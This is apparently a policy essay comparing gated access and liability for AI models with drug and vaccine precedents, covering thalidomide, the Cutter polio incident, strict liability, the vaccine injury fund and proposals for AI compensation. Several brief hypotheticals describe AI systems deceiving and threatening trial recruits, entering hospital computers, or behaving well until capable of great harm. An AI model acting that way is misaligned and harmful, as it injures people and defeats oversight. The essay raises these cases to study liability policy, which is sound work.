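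Restricting sales to selected users is safer for thalidomide than for an AI model that can hack. A thalidomide patient who breaks the rules risks injuring her own child, so she usually has a strong reason to follow them, whereas a criminal with access to a hacking model wants to cause the harm that the programme exists to prevent. A single failure can also harm more people. Suppose 400 organisations each have 25 approved users, and 1 user in 10,000 abuses the access or lets someone steal it. That failure rate would be excellent for a drug programme, but among these 10,000 users it means one expected failure, which could shut down hospitals. If the model could help someone make biological weapons, even one failure might be unacceptable.

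Unauthorised people may have used Claude Mythos during its limited release, according to a report linked in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*. The evidence is thin, and it doesn't show whether they did any harm.

An AI model is harder to copy while it stays on the developer's computers. Customers send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights, so the company can cut off a user at once, whereas a drug maker can't take back capsules a patient already has at home. The AI company loses this control once it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Competitors can also train their own models on a restricted model's answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic tries to detect and block.

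Rival developers can reach the same ability without copying anything. Thalidomide's restrictions have lasted more than 25 years because the FDA can require every legal American seller to follow similar rules. No AI company can impose its rules on competitors, so gated access mostly delays the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software. It is less useful against biological weapons because the human body has no equivalent of a software update.

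Finally, the programmes differ in who has authority over them. Celgene ran STEPS, but the FDA had to approve its terms, whereas AI companies mostly write and change their own. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it alone decides when to do so. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend or end access whenever it considers that necessary to protect its services or its business. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model may be, but not who may use it.

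Commercial pressure could push a company to admit too many customers or too few. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest level of access in two days, which helps defenders but leaves little time to investigate doubtful applicants. It also decides which security firms may build its restricted abilities into products they sell, and some of those firms might compete with its own security tools. There is no evidence that it has rejected a firm to protect those tools, but Celgene's case shows why outsiders should be able to check. A law could require an independent agency to approve the terms of access and hear appeals from rejected applicants, including competitors.

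## Should a maker pay for harm when it was not negligent?

A product can injure someone even after regulators have tested it and restricted its sale, and somebody then has to pay for that person's care. In January 1958 a California jury ordered Cutter Laboratories to compensate two children who had caught polio from its vaccine, although the jurors did not think the company had been careless. Lawyers call a maker's legal duty to pay for harm its product caused, even when the maker was not negligent, strict liability or liability without fault.

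### How live virus survived

To make Salk's vaccine, manufacturers grew three types of poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and then inactivated the virus with formaldehyde. Too little formaldehyde left live virus, and too much made the vaccine useless. Salk believed that formaldehyde destroyed a constant proportion of the surviving virus each hour, so the amount left would follow a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Manufacturers could measure the virus only for the first few days, so they extended the line to work out when none would remain.

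Suppose each millilitre starts with 10 million live virus particles and formaldehyde cuts the number tenfold every 12 hours. After three and a half days, one particle per millilitre is left. After six days there should be one in 100 litres. But if clumps of debris shield one particle in a billion from the formaldehyde, about one in every 100 1-millilitre doses will still contain live virus. Measurements from the first few days would not reveal the problem.

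Something like this probably happened at Cutter. The American Association of Immunologists' history *Polio Vaccine* (2026) blames cell debris that kept formaldehyde from reaching the virus. Goldblum, Mercado and colleagues give this explanation some support in *Effect of Filtration Procedures on Immunogenic Activity and Safety*. When they made the vaccine in Israel, straining the virus through glass filters beforehand did not make the vaccine reliably safe, but using Seitz filters did. According to Time's *Cutter Verdict*, however, US investigators blamed "inadequate inactivation" after four months but could not find the exact reasons for it.

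Safety tests should have caught the live virus. Testers injected vaccine into monkeys and added it to cell cultures, which detected the virus more reliably than the monkeys did. But the testers examined only small samples. If 1 dose in 100 contained live virus, a test of 30 doses would miss it about three times in four. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 clean doses to rule out contamination at that level with 95% confidence.

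### What federal officials had been told

The US Public Health Service, which licensed vaccines, had seen live virus in the polio vaccine before. In March 1954, two of the first six experimental lots failed its tests, and two more failed the manufacturers' own. The organisers, who had already arranged for three laboratories to test every lot, postponed the field trial for four weeks. The trial used vaccine only from Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, so its success was not evidence that Cutter could make the vaccine safely.

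On 12 April 1955, the day the polio vaccine trial's results came out, the US government licensed six manufacturers to make the vaccine. It released most lots after checking the makers' paperwork, without finishing its own tests. The Public Health Service acknowledged in its *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) that this paperwork covered only the lots makers wanted to sell. Officials had not asked about discarded lots, so they could not tell how often the process failed. When they finally saw the full records, they learned that live virus had "not infrequently" turned up after inactivation should have been complete.

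A government scientist, Bernice Eddy, had found a more specific warning. She tested six samples of Cutter's vaccine between August and November 1954, and three of them paralysed monkeys. The Washington Post's *The tainted polio vaccine that sickened and fatally paralyzed children in 1955* (2020) reports that she told William Workman, the head of her laboratory, but he never told the licensing committee. The story relies on a history by Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist in Philadelphia. The Public Health Service's detailed calendar of events, published in 1955, does not mention her results. If Offit is right, the worst failure to pass on a warning happened inside the government.

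### The outbreak and the pause

On 25 April 1955 officials learned of a paralysed child in Chicago who had received Cutter's vaccine about a week earlier. Five more cases in California followed the next day. On 27 April the surgeon general, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company notified all its distributors within an hour.

Investigators could soon show that these polio cases were not due to chance. Among the first and second graders who received Cutter's vaccine in school clinics, they found 35 cases, when they would have expected about 5. That is a relative risk of 7, which would make the vaccine responsible for about six in seven of the cases. Paralysis also tended to begin in the injected limb.

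On 7 May Scheele recommended suspending all polio vaccination while scientists inspected each manufacturer. He began clearing other companies' vaccine again on 13 May. Under the new rules, makers had to test larger samples at two stages of production, and the government placed a scientist in each of the six plants. As of November, there was no evidence against any lot released under these rules, according to *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955). The safer process was slower, and by late summer about 6.5 million children had been vaccinated instead of the planned 20 million.

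### Why the counts differ

Langmuir and his colleagues counted 204 cases of polio linked to Cutter's vaccine, about three-quarters of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Only 79 of the patients had been vaccinated; 105 were relatives of vaccinated children, and 20 caught the virus elsewhere in the community. A later study, *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963), attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine. A more recent CDC account, *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, gives 260: 94 vaccinated people, 126 relatives and 40 community contacts.

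Other figures measure different things. The publisher's summary of Offit's *The Cutter incident* (2007) gives 200 people permanently paralysed, 10 dead and 70,000 ill. The 70,000 must be an estimate, because most of those people would have had a brief illness that no doctor diagnosed as polio. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 164 people with severe paralysis and 10 deaths.

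The summary of Offit's book also gives 200,000 as the number of people injected with live virus. This may confuse injections with exposures, since Dhawan and colleagues report about 120,000 contaminated doses and at least 220,000 people exposed, including 100,000 household contacts.

Cutter may not have been the only source. Officials suspected one lot from Wyeth Laboratories, though they never found live virus in it. Dhawan and colleagues link 37 cases to Wyeth and write that the report on those cases stayed confidential. But Langmuir and his colleagues discussed the suspect lot in their 1955 paper, so officials did not hide the problem entirely.

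### Not negligent, but liable

Anne Gottsdanker was five when Cutter's vaccine paralysed both her legs. Her family sued the company, as did the family of James Phipps, a toddler with a badly disabled arm. To prove negligence, they had to show that Cutter had failed to take reasonable care. They also claimed breach of an implied warranty. Under such a warranty, the law treats the seller as having promised that the product is fit for its purpose.

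The argument over negligence depended on Salk's claim that inactivation of the virus followed a straight line. Time's *Cutter in Court* reports that Salk insisted in written testimony that his method produced safe vaccine every time, which implied that Cutter had done something wrong. Wendell Stanley, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on viruses, testified that he had often seen inactivation depart from the line, including in large vaccine factories. He called the official tests of the time "grossly inadequate".

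The jurors believed Stanley and found, by 10 votes to 2, that Cutter had not been negligent "under the conditions prevailing at the time". But they also found, by 11 to 1, that it had breached its warranty, although they complained that the law was "extremely harsh". They awarded the two families $147,300. Another 44 people had claims pending for about $10 million.

Cutter appealed, arguing that it had sold nothing to the children because their doctors had bought the vaccine from pharmacies. In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the California District Court of Appeal replied that a food company already owed this warranty to whoever ate its food, and that a vaccine also goes into the human body. Cutter also warned that strict liability would slow the development of new drugs. The judges thought this might be a good argument if the families were complaining that a vaccine had failed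 to prevent a disease, but they gave it little weight when the vaccine had caused the disease. They added that the legislature could exempt vaccines if an exemption was needed.

The judges upheld the awards without reviewing the jury's finding that Cutter was not negligent, so that finding rests on the opinion of ten jurors. Scheele made the narrower claim that investigators had found no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners.

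### Who should bear the cost?

The main argument for liability without fault is that a child injured by a vaccine should not bear the cost alone when the vaccine protects everyone else. Millions of families benefited from the polio vaccine, and a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries among them by raising the price. If the 44 waiting claimants had won the full $10 million they asked for, the cost would have been 50 cents for each of the 20 million children due for vaccination in 1955.

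Negligence is also very hard for a family to prove. Government scientists inspected Cutter's plant and still could not say exactly what had gone wrong. Under a negligence rule, the company benefits from that ignorance. If it has to pay whether or not it was negligent, it has a reason to study its own process more closely than the official rules require.

However, a company can follow every rule and still face ruinous claims. It can't easily insure against a danger nobody has discovered, and it receives only the price of each dose, while most of the value of preventing polio goes to patients and the public. It may therefore decide to make something else. If enough companies do, more children could suffer from disease than the law compensates for vaccine injuries.

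In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a power tool, the California Supreme Court extended the rule by holding that makers of defective products are strictly liable for injuries even without a warranty. The opinion, reprinted in CALI's *Strict Products Liability*, cites the Cutter case as a step in extending a rule about bad food to other dangerous goods.

### Products that nobody can make safe

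In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out a similar rule in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow. A seller must pay for injuries from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, however careful the seller was. But an explanatory note, comment k, makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody yet knows how to make safe but are still worth using. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which sometimes caused serious harm but protected people from an almost always fatal disease. Under the comment, such a product is not defective if the maker prepared it properly and gave a proper warning.

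Comment k would not have protected Cutter, because a killed-virus vaccine that contains live virus has not been properly prepared. The comment fits the residual risk of oral polio vaccine much better. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man had caught polio after taking that vaccine at a mass clinic. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not consider the vaccine defective, but it held that Wyeth had a duty to make sure people like him were warned.

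Comment k's exception fits awkwardly with the argument about spreading costs. A child whom a properly made vaccine paralyses needs as much care as Anne Gottsdanker did, and was likewise injured by a vaccine that protects other people. The exception makes more sense if the aim is to make companies more careful, since no precaution would have prevented the child's injury. Apolinsky and Van Detta (2010), in *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury*, complain that the idea of unavoidable danger makes it very hard for injured people to win their cases, and they favour sharing the cost more widely. Congress moved in that direction in 1986 by creating a compensation fund for injuries from childhood vaccines.

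### Did the verdict drive companies away?

*Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine* (Offit, 2006) argues that the Cutter case "opened a legal door" that led many companies to abandon vaccines. Offit counts 26 American vaccine makers in 1957, 17 in 1980 and 4 large ones in 2004. He attributes some of the decline to mergers but most of it to companies that stopped making vaccines. Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis, which had supplied the 1954 field trial, eventually left the vaccine business.

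The timing gives Offit's claim only limited support. He dates the departures mainly to the late 1970s and early 1980s, some twenty years after the verdict. Polizzi (1994), in *A Proposal for a Federal AIDS Immunization Policy*, cites a finding that more than half of American vaccine makers withdrew between 1968 and 1977, after large damage awards began in the late 1960s. Offit's figures show a fall of only about a third by 1980, so the two counts probably define a manufacturer differently. Both place most of the departures long after the 1958 verdict.

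The number of vaccine makers also kept falling after Congress gave them legal protection in 1986, so lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. By Offit's count, it fell by 9 in the 23 years before 1980 and by 13 in the 24 years after. Offit also mentions that Americans spend very little on preventing disease, so vaccines earn less than they should.

New vaccines also kept appearing. The 26 companies in Offit's count made 5 vaccines in 1957, while the 4 that remained in 2004 made 12. Polizzi found that more than ten American companies were working on an AIDS vaccine in the early 1990s despite complaining loudly about liability, though one large firm had pulled out of a trial over liability concerns.

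There is little evidence that the Cutter verdict caused the decline in the number of vaccine makers. Liability probably did push some companies out of the market, especially once lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine multiplied in the 1980s. But the families who sued mostly blamed the vaccine's design or its warnings, not a badly made batch as in the Cutter case. The verdict helped establish strict liability, but California courts were already extending that rule from food to other products.

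### A judgment about who pays

The jurors in the Cutter case based their decision on a warranty claim, which does not depend on what the maker knew or said. They did not accuse the company of hiding a danger, and their decision would have been the same if Cutter had published the records of every lot it discarded.

They did not condemn the polio vaccine either, and the evidence from 1955 strongly favoured using it when it was properly made. According to preliminary figures from Langmuir and his colleagues, paralytic polio struck 4.0 in 100,000 vaccinated children in New York State and 20.9 in 100,000 unvaccinated ones. Among people who received Cutter's vaccine, about 14 in 100,000 developed paralytic polio within weeks. That harm would have cancelled most of a benefit the size of New York's, and the recipients also infected relatives, so the contaminated lots were not worth using.

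Unlike thalidomide and Vioxx, the case was therefore about who should pay when a worthwhile product injures someone and nobody has proved the maker did wrong. A court could similarly order an AI company to compensate the victims of a cyberattack by its model without deciding that the company had lied or that the model should not exist.

The rule would also be harder to apply to AI. Cutter's bad lots differed from its good ones, but every copy of an AI model is the same, so a victim would usually have to argue that the design was defective. The company could reply that its model was unavoidably unsafe, and the court would then have to weigh the model's benefits against its dangers after all.

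Many victims might also never have used the model, just as most people who caught polio from Cutter's vaccine had never received it. The 1960 decision protected "consumers", but in 1969 the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in a case about a car crash. Strict liability is least useful for the largest harms. Anthropic has told investors that one catastrophe might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover. A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets.

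## How does no-fault compensation for vaccine injuries work?

Under no-fault compensation, injured people receive money from a fund without having to prove that anyone did wrong. The United States has paid for most childhood vaccine injuries this way since 1988, under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Congress wanted families to get money sooner than they would through the courts, and to stop lawsuits from driving the remaining companies out of the vaccine business.

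### The whooping cough lawsuits

The crisis began with DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Parents blamed it for seizures and brain damage in their children. They filed only nine lawsuits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American makers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, a defence of the scheme by the American Action Forum, a think tank, says that prices also rose sharply.

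The DTP vaccine often caused fever and sometimes convulsions, but it probably did not cause most of the lasting brain damage blamed on it. In 2006 the neurologist Samuel Berkovic and his colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been attributed to whooping cough vaccine, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. That test was not available in 1985, when juries were hearing from parents whose healthy babies had fallen ill within hours of an injection.

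That year an expert committee set out ten possible remedies in the National Academies' *Vaccine Injury Compensation and Liability Remedies*. The committee accepted that even properly made vaccines would severely injure a few people. Because governments promote or require most vaccines, it thought society had a responsibility to compensate the people injured. But it warned that if injured people lost the right to sue manufacturers, companies might feel less pressure to make vaccines safely. Congress compromised by requiring injured people to apply to a fund first and letting them sue afterwards on limited grounds.

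### From the tax to the award

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents, so a dose of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. The programme covers a vaccine only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress taxes it, and the health secretary adds it to the programme's list. Adults who receive a covered vaccine can claim too.

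An injured person files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), medical staff at the health department then review the records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides the case, often without a hearing. The claimant must usually show that the injury had effects lasting more than six months, required both a hospital stay and surgery, or caused death.

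The Vaccine Injury Table lists, for each vaccine, particular injuries and the period in which the first symptom must appear. For example, it covers Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, if it begins 3 to 42 days after a flu vaccine. A person who meets the table's conditions does not have to prove that the vaccine caused the illness, though the government can still defeat the claim by proving another cause. Anyone whose injury is not on the table, or began outside the listed period, has to prove that the vaccine caused it.

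Awards cover medical care and lost earnings without an overall limit. Congress capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 and set the payment for a death at the same amount. It has never raised either figure, although prices have roughly tripled since 1986. The fund also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for a losing claim if the claimant brought it in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Lawyers can't charge their clients anything more.

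A claimant who accepts an award gives up the right to sue the manufacturer. A claimant who rejects the decision, or who withdraws after 240 days without a decision, may go to court. The government told the Supreme Court that 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted their awards.

People who sue can still argue that, like Cutter, the company made a bad batch. They can also argue that its warnings were inadequate, though a company that followed the federal rules is usually protected unless they have clear evidence of negligence, fraud or deliberate withholding of information. But Congress barred most lawsuits claiming that a properly made vaccine with adequate warnings was too dangerous, and created a fund to compensate the injured instead.

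### Two claims from start to finish

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received a DTP vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within 24 hours, had more than 100 in the next month, and was left with a seizure disorder and delayed development. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995, arguing that she had two injuries on the table. The health department had narrowed the table's entries for DTP a month earlier. A special master rejected the claim in December 2002. The fund paid $126,800 for their lawyers and costs but nothing for Hannah. Her parents rejected the decision, sued the vaccine's maker in 2005, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2011.

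Margaret Althen's injury was not listed on the Vaccine Injury Table, so she had to prove that a vaccine caused it. She received a tetanus vaccine in 1997 and within weeks developed inflammation of the nerve behind one eye, which later spread to her brain. She filed a claim in 2000, and in 2003 a special master denied it because she could not produce published research linking the vaccine to her illness. A judge overturned that decision later the same year, and in 2005 a federal appeals court agreed that Althen was entitled to compensation. The court reasoned that requiring published studies would prevent people with very rare injuries from winning their claims, because few researchers study those injuries.

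The appeals court's test still governs claims that fall outside the table. A claimant needs a medical theory connecting the vaccine with the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. She does not need a study showing that the vaccine more than doubles the risk. This test is generous by scientific standards, so the fund will sometimes pay for illnesses that vaccines did not cause. A stricter test would leave more people unpaid for real vaccine injuries that researchers have not studied.

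### What the fund has paid

Between 1988 and 1 August 2026, people filed about 30,100 petitions, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that runs the programme. By then, the programme had compensated 13,310 of them, dismissed 13,360, and paid out $5.67 billion, including about $650 million for lawyers' fees and costs.

The agency also compares awards with the number of doses distributed. The table below covers petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 that the programme has decided, sorted by the first vaccine each petition named.

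| Vaccine | Doses distributed (millions) | People compensated | Compensated per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 2,714 | 8,289 | 3.1 |
| Tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough booster (Tdap) | 407 | 1,038 | 2.6 |
| Human papillomavirus (HPV) | 177 | 223 | 1.3 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 147 | 169 | 1.2 |
| Rotavirus | 167 | 67 | 0.4 |
| All covered vaccines | 5,652 | 11,050 | 2.0 |

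HRSA states an overall compensation rate of about 1 per million doses, but its own figures give about 2. There were 2.6 decided petitions per million doses. Payments from fiscal 2006 to 2024, including legal fees, totaled about $3.7 billion, or roughly $660,000 per million doses.

None of these figures measures how often vaccines injure people. About 59% of the awards were settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine was to blame. Counting only cases that the government conceded or a court decided gives 0.8 per million. The figures also leave out injured people who never file. The CDC estimates that current rotavirus vaccines cause a bowel obstruction in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants. At three doses each, 167 million doses would cover about 56 million infants, so even the lower rate implies more than 500 cases, but the fund compensated only 67. Many of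 the others probably recovered without surgery and did not qualify.

The typical claim has also changed. Congress designed the programme for brain-damaged children who needed care for life, but it now deals mostly with flu vaccine, and many claimants are adults with shoulder injuries from misplaced injections. The average award fell from about $638,000 in fiscal 1997 to about $138,000 by 2025, while legal costs rose from 5% of spending to 31%.

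### Who pushes for a safer vaccine?

Hannah's parents argued in court that Lederle should have sold a safer design of the vaccine. The 1986 Act protects vaccine makers from claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the maker had prepared the vaccine properly and given proper warnings. The judges had to decide whether a side effect counted as unavoidable if a different design would have prevented it.

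The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to two that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient could always avoid the side effect, so the word "unavoidable" would protect nobody unless courts took the design as given. He also thought Congress had sensibly left the trade-off between safety and effectiveness to federal experts. He added that companies would be unlikely to return to the market if they had to pay for the fund and still face the least predictable kind of lawsuit.

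Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought Congress had meant to adopt the existing exception for unavoidably unsafe products. On her reading, a company would escape liability only if it showed that no practical alternative would have removed the side effect without making the vaccine much less useful or more expensive. She warned that the ruling left a "regulatory vacuum", because Congress had never told the FDA to check whether each vaccine had the best possible design. The FDA can refuse or withdraw a dangerous vaccine, but a company that already sells an acceptable one may have little reason to replace it with a better one.

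Scalia answered that the Act orders the health secretary to promote safer childhood vaccines and requires doctors and manufacturers to report side effects. The history of DTP gives him some support. Japan adopted a gentler whooping cough vaccine in 1981, but American children were still receiving the old one when lawsuits were most frequent. The United States licensed the gentler type in 1991 and recommended it for all childhood doses in 1997, after the fund had opened. So the threat of lawsuits did not bring a quick change, and the change still came after lawsuits were limited. But this is one vaccine, and companies could not yet count on the protection they now have, because lower courts disagreed about design claims until 2011.

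### Delay, autism and the fight over the table

Congress told special masters to decide claims within 240 days. Decisions now take two to three years on average. By the end of September 2025, more than 3,400 petitions were pending, or about 425 for each of the eight special masters the law allows. Yearly filings had risen by 62% in a decade.

Claimants also complain that a scheme meant to be informal feels like a lawsuit. Justice Department lawyers contest doubtful claims, and both sides hire medical experts. Some dispute is hard to avoid for claims outside the Vaccine Injury Table, because the facts are often unclear and, without a challenge, the fund would pay almost anyone who fell ill after a vaccination. The delays are easier to fix, since Congress could use separate money to hire more special masters. It could also raise the caps on compensation without soon emptying the fund. *Overview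 and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) put the balance at $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025, more than 20 times what the fund pays out in a year.

The largest group of claims concerned autism. More than 5,000 families filed, most of them between 2002 and 2004, and the court chose six test cases. Special masters heard evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and on thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and rejected all six claims in 2009 and 2010. They then dismissed more than 4,300 petitions of all kinds in fiscal 2011 and 2012. These dismissals explain much of why the programme's record looks poor. Half of all claimants since 1988 have lost, but about three-quarters of those in the table above won.

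The argument resumed when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, became health secretary in 2025. That July he called the programme broken and complained that families had to fight a government with unlimited money. His department has since received a petition to expand the table to more than 300 conditions, and news reports have suggested he might add autism himself. He can change the table by regulation after consulting an advisory commission and the public, though opponents can challenge him in court.

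Supporters of a longer table argue that families should not have to wait decades for studies that nobody has funded. HRSA acknowledges that the table has always reflected policy as well as science. Critics such as the American Action Forum accept that the caps and delays need attention, but fear that paying for conditions without good evidence would undermine the bargain that keeps companies in the market. Compensating every child with autism, for example, would exhaust the fund. The CDC estimates that 1 in 31 American eight-year-olds has autism, which would be about 116,000 children from each year's births. At $250,000 each, the fund could pay fewer than 19,000 of them. A time limit for first symptoms would exclude many, but the government would still be telling parents that it presumes a link that large studies have failed to find.

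Two other changes could affect the programme less directly. In August 2026 HHS asked the public whether it should change its categories of vaccine recommendation (HHS, *Request for Information*, 2026). A new vaccine can enter the programme only with a routine recommendation, so weaker recommendations would leave more people outside it. In October the department announced a clinic for vaccine injuries at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, 2026). Doctors miss or ignore many side effects, so paying them to report could uncover real harms, but it could also bring in many reports of illnesses that followed vaccination by coincidence.

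### Copying the scheme for AI

Several writers want similar funds for AI. *Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran, 2025) proposes one for regulatory sandboxes, in which a government relaxes some rules so that companies can test new products under supervision. If a product injures someone, the victim may be unable to show that the company broke a rule, because the government had suspended it. Most sandboxes still leave the company liable, and Utah's expressly protects the state from any claim.

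Tran gives four reasons for a public fund. A government that designs and supervises an experiment shares responsibility for the results. Victims would not have to explain how an opaque system failed or which of its many suppliers was at fault. Small companies, especially in poorer countries, could take part without risking bankruptcy. People might trust experiments more if they knew they would be compensated for any harm. The first reason is the best because it resembles the argument that governments owe something to children they urged to be vaccinated. That reason applies much less when a company releases a model on its own initiative.

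Similar proposals came earlier. In 2013 Kevin Funkhouser suggested adapting the vaccine programme to driverless cars. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin later proposed that, once such cars are common, their makers should pay for every injury that arises from driving them, whether or not the car was defective. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argued in 2021 that medical AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation, because a patient may never learn whether a doctor, a hospital or a program caused a wrong diagnosis.

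All of these schemes need an injury that someone can identify, a rule for linking it to the product, and a levy on the people who benefit. Driverless cars fit well, because a crash has a time and place, the car keeps a record, and a government could charge makers by the mile. Medical AI fits less well, because patients are already ill and a missed tumour might have killed them anyway. A scheme could still use a table in narrow cases, for example to presume that a program caused the harm if it marked a scan as clear when independent radiologists could plainly see a tumour.

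A table like the one for vaccine injuries could also cover some damage by AI agents. If a developer's transcripts show that its model entered a hospital's computers, and the computers failed within a day, the law could presume that the model caused the failure unless the developer proved otherwise. Suppose a fund compensated 1,000 such victims a year, at $100,000 each. The total of $100 million would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a levy would spread the cost across the industry. The fund would work only if victims or officials could see the transcripts.

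Tran also hopes to cover disinformation, discrimination and social polarisation, but an injury table could not easily include these harms. Millions of people may each lose a little trust in the news, and nobody can say how much of the loss each system caused.

A fund that also protected AI companies from lawsuits would make Sotomayor's worry more serious. When vaccine makers got their protection, the FDA already had to approve each vaccine and could revoke its licence. AI companies face no regulator with that power, so the threat of damages is one of the few outside pressures on their designs. Tran avoids this problem by keeping strict liability alongside the fund.

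### Harms that no fund can pay for

The vaccine fund works because injuries are rare and independent of one another, so officials can predict roughly what they will owe each year. A catastrophe would produce all its claims at once. If an AI-designed virus killed as many Americans as COVID-19 did, about 1.2 million, a fund paying the vaccine programme's $250,000 per death would owe $300 billion, about 64 times the vaccine fund's balance.

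A government could promise to cover losses above a fixed amount. The United States has partly done this for nuclear accidents, under a law that the National Academies listed as a model for insuring vaccine makers. But taxpayers would then carry the largest risks while the companies kept the profits. A bad enough disaster would also kill taxpayers, and if it killed everyone, no compensation could be paid.

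Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes charging companies before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's actual loss) when a small accident is evidence that the company risked one too large to insure. One of his examples is an AI system that recruits people for a clinical trial by deceiving and threatening them. The harm to those people is limited, but when the company released the system, it could not have been sure that the failure would be so small.

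Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. If regulators value each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 billion (0.0001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million). No court could collect $10 trillion after the disaster. Suppose the same release also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, a minor accident with the same underlying cause. If a court charged $10 billion for each near miss, the company's expected cost would be $1 billion, equal to the expected harm. The company would then have a financial reason to make the model safer if it could do so for less than that. Weil would also require insurance, so that damages would be paid even if a company had too little money.

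Amodei drew a similar lesson from the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which did little damage. Weil's rule is the opposite of the vaccine programme, which awards no punitive damages. American courts would have to change their practice to adopt it. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. In the example above, a near miss that did $1 million of damage would bring a penalty 10,000 times as large.

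Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and any error in their estimate would change the penalty in proportion. Some catastrophes might happen without a near miss first, particularly if a model behaved well until it was capable of doing great harm. And a company that expected to pay $10 billion for a small accident would have a strong reason to hide it, so Weil's rule would need inspectors who could read the company's records without its permission.

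## What happens when makers are shielded from lawsuits in an emergency?

In 1976, ten years before it created the fund for childhood vaccine injuries, Congress protected the makers of one vaccine, for swine flu, from lawsuits because they had stopped producing it. Early that year, doctors had found four cases of swine flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus looked similar to the one that caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed at least 20 million people, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for money to vaccinate the whole country.

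### The swine flu programme

Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Apolinsky and Van Detta trace this largely to *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a 1974 case in which a federal appeals court held Wyeth liable for a polio case caused by its oral vaccine. Wyeth had put a warning in the package. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by telling the prescribing doctor, who weighs the risk for each patient. But a nurse had given this vaccine at a county clinic, without a doctor weighing the patient's risk. Officials planned to give tens of millions of people the swine flu vaccine in much the same way.

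In June 1976 Congress received a bill to make the government carry the risk of lawsuits over the swine flu vaccine. Congress did not act on it, and the manufacturers stopped production. That summer an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia unrelated to flu, frightened Congress into passing the Swine Flu Act. Under the Act, an injured person sued the United States instead of the company. Courts required proof that the vaccine had caused the injury, but not that anyone was at fault. The Act set no limit on damages, and it let the government recover its costs from a company that had been negligent.

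About 40 million Americans received the vaccine within two months, but the pandemic never came. Recipients developed the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome at seven times the usual rate, which implies that the vaccine caused most of their cases. Officials halted the programme, and by 1985 the government had paid over $90 million in damages, or about $2.25 per person vaccinated.

The programme has a reputation as a fiasco, mainly because officials vaccinated so many people against a pandemic that did not happen. Its liability rule worked better, because the companies made the vaccine, injured people could still sue, and a careless manufacturer could still end up paying. But the government had agreed to cover claims with no limit on the total, and later governments were more reluctant to do that.

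### The PREP Act

In December 2005, when officials feared a pandemic of bird flu, Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act). It lets the health secretary issue a declaration that protects from lawsuits everyone who makes, distributes or gives a "covered countermeasure", such as a vaccine, drug, test or device for use against a particular threat. The secretary can do this during an emergency or when there is a credible risk of a future one.

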